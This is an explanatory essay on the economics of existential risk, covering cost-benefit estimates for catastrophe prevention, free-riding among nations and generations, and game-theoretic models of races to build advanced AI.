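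They convert that cut into money using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. American agencies infer it mainly from wages. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for an extra $700 a year, then 10,000 such workers together receive $7 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

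A catastrophe that killed five of the world's nine billion people would give each American a five-in-nine chance of dying. The package therefore cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 expected lives among 330 million people. Shulman and Thornley value each at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. They also suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount at 7% a year:

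181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is more than one and a half times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

Most of these assumptions lower the estimate. The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, and using that value alone would double the benefit to about $1.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley also think that 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the package's effect. With an effect of that size, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

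The weak point of the argument is its figure for the package's effect, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Ord's estimates only make it plausible that the risk is large enough to be cut by 0.1 percentage points, and they do not enter the formula. That cut is about an eighteenth of the decade's risk if Ord's estimates are right, but more than half of it if the true risk is a tenth as large. On the most conservative assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of 0.06 percentage points.

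The package can also be worth its cost on average even if part of it is not. Suppose the best half delivers three quarters of the benefit. That half would be worth $485 billion and cost $200 billion, while the other half would be worth $161 billion and cost the same. A self-interested government would buy only the better half, but it would still spend $20 billion a year, compared with the about $3 billion the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019.

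The case is firmest for pandemics, because it doesn't rely on estimates of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. Cutting that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year to Americans alone, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

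Cooperation would still justify some measures that national self-interest would not. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that splits the bill. Measured by output, Americans receive about a quarter of the world's benefit, so the cut would be worth roughly $2.5 trillion to the world. Free-riding can explain why nobody funds such a cut when it costs between $646 billion and $2.5 trillion, but it less easily explains why the United States passes up cheaper ones.

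### Spending on the risk from AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), asks a similar question about AI alone. Officials value an American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual output per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it is roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk, and spending may not remove much of it.

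Jones models a country that faces a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In a draft from March 2025, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for the decade, even if it cares nothing for future generations. When Jones varies the assumptions at random over 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

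These figures appear to be much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that the equation balancing cost against benefit counts one year of lost consumption instead of ten. If all ten years are counted, Jones's baseline country should spend nothing, because even its first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

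In the published version of the paper, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That could well be right, but only if the money reduces risk more effectively than it does in the draft's baseline. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's American GDP. On Jones's baseline, it would cut the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a cut twenty times as large, though across several dangers. Jones's baseline is probably too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, since so little has been spent that cheap opportunities should remain. Still, whether the United States is neglecting its own interest depends more on how effectively spending reduces risk than on any other number, and nobody has good data on it.

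*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk of doom from AI, a similarly large figure. But the paper assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so the figure is again a ceiling. The planner also acts for all of society, so the figure does not measure what one nation would pay for its own sake.

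### Small and poor countries

A measure that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, would save an expected 34,000 lives among 340 million Americans. At the current official US value of $14.2 million per life, that is worth $483 billion. Among 70 million Britons, it would save an expected 7,000 lives. In 2018, Britain's transport department valued preventing a fatal accident at about £2 million (Francis 2018, *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*). At that value, the measure is worth £14 billion to Britain, about a twenty-fifth of what it is worth to the United States, because Britain's population and the value it places on a life are each about a fifth as large.

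Part of the difference between American and European values of a life comes from method, not income. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay. Neither figure represents cash that a treasury could collect. Francis quotes the British department's warning that its estimates "do not represent actual costs incurred". If a government spends £10 billion for a benefit valued at £14 billion, only the £10 billion will appear in its accounts.

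Shulman and Thornley's package would save about 39,000 British lives in expectation, worth £78 billion, or £40 billion after discounting at 7%. It would cost roughly £300 billion, more than seven times the discounted benefit to Britain. On the more generous assumptions that the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit to Britain rises to about £290 billion, almost enough to cover the cost. The United States' self-interest would justify the package even on the conservative assumptions.

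Poorer countries have even less reason to act alone. If the value of a life falls in proportion to income, it would be $142,000 in a country with a hundredth of America's income per head. If that country had 140 million people, the one-in-10,000 measure would save 14,000 of them but would be worth only $2 billion to the country.

Most countries are closer to these cases than to the American one. Free-riding may be enough to explain why they do not fund protection on a global scale, although they would gain from paying a share of it. The challenge to Ord's explanation applies to the United States, and probably to China, whose economy is about two thirds as large.

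### Other reasons for neglect

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a list of human failings that could produce the same neglect: policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, people struggle to estimate the chances of rare or unprecedented events, and the danger may be unfamiliar. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, a 2025 article in *Risks*, suggests that societies invest little partly because they have not seen the benefits stated in monetary terms, which they usually use to make decisions.

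Officials may think existential risk is someone else's responsibility. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of *The Precipice* quotes Ord's account of raising the subject with senior politicians and civil servants, who were concerned but felt that the greatest risks facing humanity were "above my pay grade".

Shulman and Thornley point to free-riding within a country. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but campaigning for one takes a great deal of a person's time and brings that person only a tiny part of the benefit, so politicians hear little demand for protection. This has the same structure as the free-riding among nations that Ord describes, but a treaty would not solve it.

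These explanations lead to different expectations.

| Main cause of neglect | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Free-riding between nations | Large countries buy whatever pays for their own people, and cost-sharing raises spending |
| Short political terms | Governments also neglect slow-acting measures whose benefits stay at home |
| Unfamiliarity or bias | Spending rises, and stays up, after people have lived through a disaster |
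| Nobody's job | Spending rises once an office has the duty and a budget |
| Free-riding among citizens | Spending rises where a committed group lobbies for it |
| Domestic conflict over who pays | Policy changes with the party in power, and measures without organised losers pass easily |

Covid-19 is close to a test of why governments spend so little on prevention. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The country has since recorded more than 1.2 million deaths. Yet according to Shulman and Thornley, Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when President Biden's Build Back Better bill became the Inflation Reduction Act, and the PREVENT Pandemics Act contained only about $2 billion in new spending. Unfamiliarity can hardly be the main reason, at least for ordinary pandemics. Free-riding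 between nations cannot be the main reason either, if prevention is worth $32 billion a year to Americans alone. The lack of a lobby fits better. Short political terms also fit better, since people gave up a lot while the danger was present, but Congress spent little once the benefit lay beyond the next election.

Free-riding could still explain some of the delay. If the United States and China would each gain from a measure even when paying for it alone, each may wait in the hope that the other will pay. But a government waiting for this reason would have worked out what the measure was worth to it, and would be pressing its rival to act. Officials who think the whole subject is beyond their authority are not waiting for this reason.

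#### The dispute over climate policy

There is much more evidence on climate policy, and political scientists disagree about how to interpret it. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for the free-riding account weak. They argued that if this account were right, governments would respond to one another's policies in kind, and would do little without a formal agreement to limit free-riding. They found neither pattern. In their view, climate policy depends mainly on distributive conflict, a struggle within each country between those who would gain from the policy and those who would lose.

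Kennard and Schnakenberg, in *Comment* (2023), replied that standard models of collective action imply neither pattern, so Aklin and Mildenberger's tests can't show whether countries are free-riding. The spending model supports this argument, since its nations spend something without any agreement and may spend less when others spend more. Unilateral emissions cuts are therefore not evidence against free-riding.

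Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), whose title puts the burden of proof back on those who see free-riding in climate politics. This is partly fair, because a theory compatible with both action and inaction gains little support from passing a test it could not fail. A better test would be whether a country does less when others do more, but the results are hard to interpret, because a country may also copy its neighbours' policies after seeing them succeed, which can hide free-riding in the data.

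The American record on the social cost of carbon suggests that domestic conflict drove the policy on counting harm to foreigners. The policy reversed with each change of party, while America's share of the damage did not swing back and forth in the same way.

Domestic conflict probably matters most for existential risk where safety requires restraint. A limit on a profitable technology has identifiable losers who will fight it, whereas a network of sewage monitors mostly costs each taxpayer a little. If the main obstacles are domestic, a large country could start by giving an office responsibility for these risks and the money to act on them, without waiting for other nations. Even then, an international agreement might help by making someone responsible for the problem and setting a date for the work, though this reason is not part of Ord's argument.

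### People who are not yet born

Even if governments overcame these obstacles and acted together, they would still neglect future people, which is the last step of Ord's argument. This gap arguably matters more than the one between nations. If every living person counted equally, perfect cooperation would multiply the value the United States places on protection by 24, while counting future people could multiply it by thousands. If ten billion people live in each century for the next million years, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, or about 12,000 for every person now alive.

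Thorstad, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), argues that such figures ignore what later generations will do. Even if this generation survives, a later one may not. If the risk of extinction in every later century is r, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries. Cutting this century's risk by an amount f then adds only f/r centuries on average. If f is one percentage point, the cut adds 0.05 centuries, or five years, when later centuries each carry a 20% risk, and a thousand years when they each carry a 0.1% risk.

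This formula lets us compare the gap between generations with the gap between nations. The table assumes that ten billion people live in each later century and that the 8.3 billion people now alive have 40 years left on average. The last column shows the factor by which people alive today undervalue protection if they count only their own remaining years.

| Risk in each later century | Humanity's expected future | Factor of undervaluation |
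|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 15 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 3,000 |

Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six. If later centuries are similarly dangerous, the gap between generations is smaller than the American factor of 24 and far smaller than the British factor of 119. The gap exceeds the British factor only if the later risk falls below about 2.5% a century.

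The population may also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If each lives for 80 years, the factor is between 6 and 8, even with no further risk of extinction. This is only one possibility, since demographers cannot reliably forecast that far ahead, but it shows how much the larger figures depend on many more people being born.

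The gap between generations is the larger one only if our descendants are both safe and numerous. Ord expects the danger to fall after a period of unusually high risk, but Thorstad doubts it will. Their disagreement does not affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because an American alive today gains just as much from not dying in a pandemic whether or not the 23rd century is dangerous.

#### Whether the gap changes what governments should do

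Shulman and Thornley argue that the gap between generations matters less in practice than in theory. They expect a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave the future overwhelming weight. The best measures would pass either test, and each measure adopted reduces the benefit of others. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping into the population and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of escape removes 0.5 percentage points. But if an early-warning network has already halved the chance of catastrophe after an escape, the same safer research removes only 0.25 points.

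Cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build a refuge in which a small group could survive and rebuild, because it would save few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would instead justify funding refuges by people's concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Arguments seem to increase such concern. In a survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50% did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

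The gap would be harder to dismiss if safety required large sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive living people of new medicines and better goods. A patient who needs a cure within ten years and a person born in 2300 may want very different amounts of caution. Cost-benefit analysis that counts only living people will favor the amount that suits the patient.

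Present generations also cannot bargain with future ones. Thorstad treats existential risk as a coordination problem between generations, with each tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per generation and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to restore that average. Nations can inspect one another and retaliate against cheating, but a generation has few ways to monitor or punish later ones.

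How long an agreement lasts matters a great deal. If every century carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, a treaty that halves the risk for one century adds half a century to humanity's expected future. If every later generation keeps the treaty, so that the risk stays at 10%, it adds five centuries.

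## Why a nation acting alone creates too much risk

Suppose a country of 70 million people is considering a project that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 70,000 at home and 8.3 million worldwide. If the government thinks the benefits to its own people are worth as much as saving 100,000 lives, it will go ahead, because those benefits exceed its people's expected loss. But the world's expected loss is 83 times the country's gain.

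Nearly all of that loss is an externality. The country would accept any risk up to 0.14%, where expected deaths at home reach 100,000. A government that counted everyone's deaths would accept no more than 0.0012%, or about one in 83,000. The country's limit is therefore 119 times too high. Britain, which has the same population, undervalues protection by the same factor.

When a country causes ordinary damage abroad, the victims can demand compensation, and the prospect of paying may make the country more careful. Extinction would leave nobody to demand compensation, so anything that deters a country from a project that risks extinction has to work before the project starts.

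The problem also depends on the country keeping the project's benefits while other countries share the risks. If the benefits were spread as evenly as the risks, the country would receive 1/119 of each and would approve only projects that were good for the world. Research on a vaccine that the country plans to give away might come close to this. A new weapon is the opposite case, since much of what its owner gains is a loss to its rivals.

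A self-interested country will not accept just any risk, because its own people would die too. To justify a 10% chance of extinction, this country would need a gain worth the lives of seven million of its own people. Few peacetime projects offer that much, but a government might value escaping domination by a hostile power at least as highly. Rivalry can therefore lead countries to accept much larger risks than profit alone would.

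### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this process. The paper is about AI, but the model fits any technology that offers a large prize for finishing first. The competing "teams" could be companies or nations.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it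 as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

In the simplest case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, so the cut costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

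se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With five teams (n = 5), e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team then has an 8% chance of winning safely, compared with 20% if they all took full precautions. They can all work this out, but none of them gains by being more careful alone.

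When each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore tend to take fewer precautions than stronger ones.

When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2. It would try, because it would rather have a 20% chance of success than see its rival win. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, again up to 1.

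The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, because losing is worse for each team. Adding teams usually does too. A team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, and with more rivals it expects to win less often, so it has less reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a later model, in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

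The most surprising result is that knowing about capabilities usually increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that it would lack without that knowledge. But with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

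These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, and that one team always builds the technology. This rules out important possibilities, such as an agreement among all the teams not to build it.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors, and that countries may face a similar choice. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that reached at most 10%, 60%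 or 90%, depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all drove unsafe development. Participants' attitudes to risk alone could not explain it.

In that experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, as it does in an earlier model of AI races, *To regulate or not* (2019). The experiment therefore doesn't show how people treat a danger to others, but it does suggest that rivalry encourages recklessness even when reckless people bear the whole risk themselves.

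### Would an informed state race?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book that calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A page on its website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, argues that no state would race to build superintelligence if it understood the threat. The page points out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. But the page also concedes that some state might be reckless enough to try if it believed that AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

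The disagreement is therefore partly about a number. An essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows how much depends on it. Two countries each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 10 to a country, losing it costs 10, and extinction costs 90. If neither builds, both get 0, and if both build, each is equally likely to win. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control and everyone dies. A country's payoffs are then:

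- if it builds alone, 10(1 − q) − 90q
- if only the other builds, −10(1 − q) − 90q
- if both build, −90q

If both countries believe that q is 5%, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's first.

| q = 5% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by building, whether B holds back (5 instead of 0) or builds (−4.5 instead of −14). The same is true for B, so both build, although both would have preferred that neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

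Now suppose they believe that q is 20%.

| q = 20% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to build if B builds, because −18 is better than −26. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Each side does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

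The game changes where building alone is worth exactly nothing. If W is the value of winning and D the cost of extinction, that happens at

q = W / (W + D)

Here the crossover is 10%. It would be 1% if extinction were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two were equal.

The objection is correct when disaster is almost certain. If the chance of disaster, q, is 100%, a country that builds always gets −90, while one that holds back might get 0. But if q is 5%, two well-informed and purely self-interested states would race, as the book's website partly concedes. Ord's claim therefore still holds for dangers that governments think are real but small.

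Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar condition from different assumptions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop it, and each chooses between a careful pace and a hasty one. Let A be the payoff for arriving first, B the payoff for arriving second, and c the cost to each country if either is hasty. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a hasty one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

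(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game with the structure of an assurance game if c is larger. If the first country gets 100, the second gets 20 and x is 0.3, haste is worth an extra 16, so the countries can sustain restraint only if they believe haste would cost each of them more than 16. Another RAND study, RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the countries sabotage each other although both would grow faster by cooperating. Adding new weapons or the threat of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes a possibility when the author adds existential risk.

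#### What restraint requires

An assurance game is much more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but a country that holds back still takes a risk. In the example with q at 20%, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 81% if q is 12% and falls to 11% if q is 50%. So just above the crossover, an agreement is possible in principle but requires a great deal of trust.

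The harm from losing a race does not affect the crossover, which depends only on whether a country would build when its rival holds back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point in reply to supporters of racing, who often stress how terrible it would be to lose. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that a country months behind on AGI might be left behind permanently, and Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The harm from losing does affect how much trust is necessary. If that harm is 30 instead of 10, a country facing a 20% risk needs to be 62% confident in its rival, up from 44%.

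The payoffs might also differ for the people who decide. One commenter on the essay points out that fast progress in AI could let an ageing leader live for a very long time instead of dying. Such a leader would value winning more relative to extinction, and would keep building AI at higher levels of risk.

The two tables also leave out most of the people in danger. If the two countries are the United States and China, about 6.5 billion other people share the risk of extinction. In this example, winning only transfers 10 from one country to the other, so any risk leaves the two countries worse off in total. If AI also brought large benefits to everyone, a small enough risk could be worth taking, and both countries might prefer that both build.

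### Races that are already under way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, where the first to deploy takes almost the whole prize. If the technology goes wrong, the disaster strikes both players, whoever deployed it. The expected harm from a disaster is therefore the same for a player who moves first or second, so it doesn't make either player wait, however large it is. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In the model, this region grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value but the players still go ahead.

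The size of the disaster cancels out only if the rival will deploy its system in any case, because holding back then saves no one. If holding back makes the disaster less likely, its size matters again. Tan draws this distinction when comparing the model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which the players choose before the race has begun. But a race can also slow down after it has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so its conduct partly determines what they do.

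Tan suggests sharing the prize, so that coming second is less of a loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* identifies three incentives to race: the contest for the prize, impatience, and the harm to others that a racer does not take into account. Sharing the prize would remove only the first. It would not make the two racers consider the harm to everyone else.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing to develop the technology with full precautions. A state that pauses might still get there first, so its caution can prevent a catastrophe even if the other state races. Let C be the cost of a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty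 about whether superintelligence can be built, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the boundaries drop to 0.8 and 5.9, so a less lopsided prize makes restraint easier.

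Inequality between the states creates another problem. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both take the same precautions, and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races. Because the leader is cautious, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by taking fewer precautions.

#### Races in which the players can respond

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and examines why two companies that would both rather stop might fail to. In its model, disaster can happen only while a company is advancing the technology, and a company that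 stops can never restart. If the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop as long as the other does. If each also sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop before the technology passes a certain point.

Delay and mistrust can undo this result. In a numerical example with time measured in years, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is worth ten times a company's annual profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 times. But if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival, neither company gains by stopping alone, and endless racing is an equilibrium. Nobody would expect such a long delay in practice, so slow news is not the main obstacle when the danger is this extreme.

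Mistrust is harder to overcome. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which each company suspects that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help, because it tempts each company to wait for that news before stopping itself. In the same example, with about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, the companies can stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive, but not if it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years. A company benefits from stopping first only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 years.

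A later paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which a company can develop its technology, and the danger begins when technology gets ahead of safety. Own progress raises a company's profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If λ summarises the risk of disaster from racing, there are three cases:

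- λ below (1 − g)(α − β): racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint is not.
- λ between that value and (1 − g)α: racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- λ above (1 − g)α: unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, two equally advanced companies get a payoff of 0.40 each if both keep pace with safety and 0.34 each if both race. But in a related case where the rival keeps racing, a company with a small lead gets 0.345 if it races too and 0.340 if it slows down, and even that tiny difference is enough to keep it racing.

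In these papers, secrecy is dangerous when companies can respond to each other, because a company that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that such delays make restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose only once, knowing a rival's capability instead makes them less careful.

The companies in the model consider only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to restrain them could still be far too high for everyone else, as in the example of the country with 70 million people. The most troublesome dangers may therefore be moderate ones, because racers who would hold back if death looked certain may still accept a small chance of extinction.

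### When nations disagree about the danger

The payoff tables use the same estimate of the risk for both countries. If A instead puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will build whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but it can see that B won't, so it builds as well and gets −18 instead of −26. One optimistic country is therefore enough to start a race that a more worried rival would have preferred to avoid.

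Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at exactly a 10% chance of extinction, so governments that consulted different experts could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about which game they were playing.

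Disagreement can cause harm even without rivalry or selfishness. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some action alone. If each relies on their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should, because only one person needs to overestimate the benefits for the action to be taken. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value, and so may have paid too much.

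One example from the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is geoengineering, in which a single nation might try to cool the whole planet. Suppose a scheme would do more harm than good, and each government able to carry it out has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises quickly as the number of such governments grows.

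| Governments able to act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If ten governments took a majority vote instead, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.015% if their errors are independent. But governments read many of the same studies, so their errors are not independent. If all ten relied on one flawed report, the chance would stay at 10% even with a vote.

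The same arithmetic can favour independent action, which *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends. Suppose a scheme would be beneficial, but each of ten governments has only a 40% chance of recognising this. At least one will act 99% of the time, while a majority will approve only 17% of the time. A rule that prevents rash decisions will therefore also block some good ideas that most people misjudge. For existential risks there is a strong reason to accept this loss, since a group that wrongly rejects a good idea can usually reconsider, but nobody can undo an extinction. The reason is weaker if the idea would prevent a catastrophe and there is little time left.

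AI developers may already face the curse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer could determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer than 72 could have afforded to build the most advanced systems, but the table shows that even five contenders can be too many.

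Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. This might be enough among well-meaning parties, because a party that finds everyone else more pessimistic has good reason to doubt its own estimate. A nation in a race has less reason to listen, because it may suspect that its rivals are exaggerating the danger to hold it back, and it expects to keep most of the gains if it is right.

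## How one nation's effort combines with the efforts of others

The spending examples so far treated the world's protection as the sum of every nation's effort. That is right for greenhouse gases, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but many dangers work differently. The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a family that builds higher than its neighbours gains nothing from the extra height. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the amount of free-riding to expect depends on how efforts combine.

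### Four rules

Suppose four countries make efforts of 8, 5, 2 and 1 against a common danger.

| Rule | Protection for everyone | Whose extra unit helps | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: efforts add up | 16 | Anyone's | All countries pay a share |
| Best shot: only the largest effort counts | 8 | Only that of the country already doing 8 | Others help the leader to pay |
| Weakest link: only the smallest effort counts | 1 | Only that of the country doing 1 | Others help or press the laggard |
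| Threshold: nothing works below a total of 20 | 0 | Nobody's, until the total reaches 20 | Each promises to do more if the others will |

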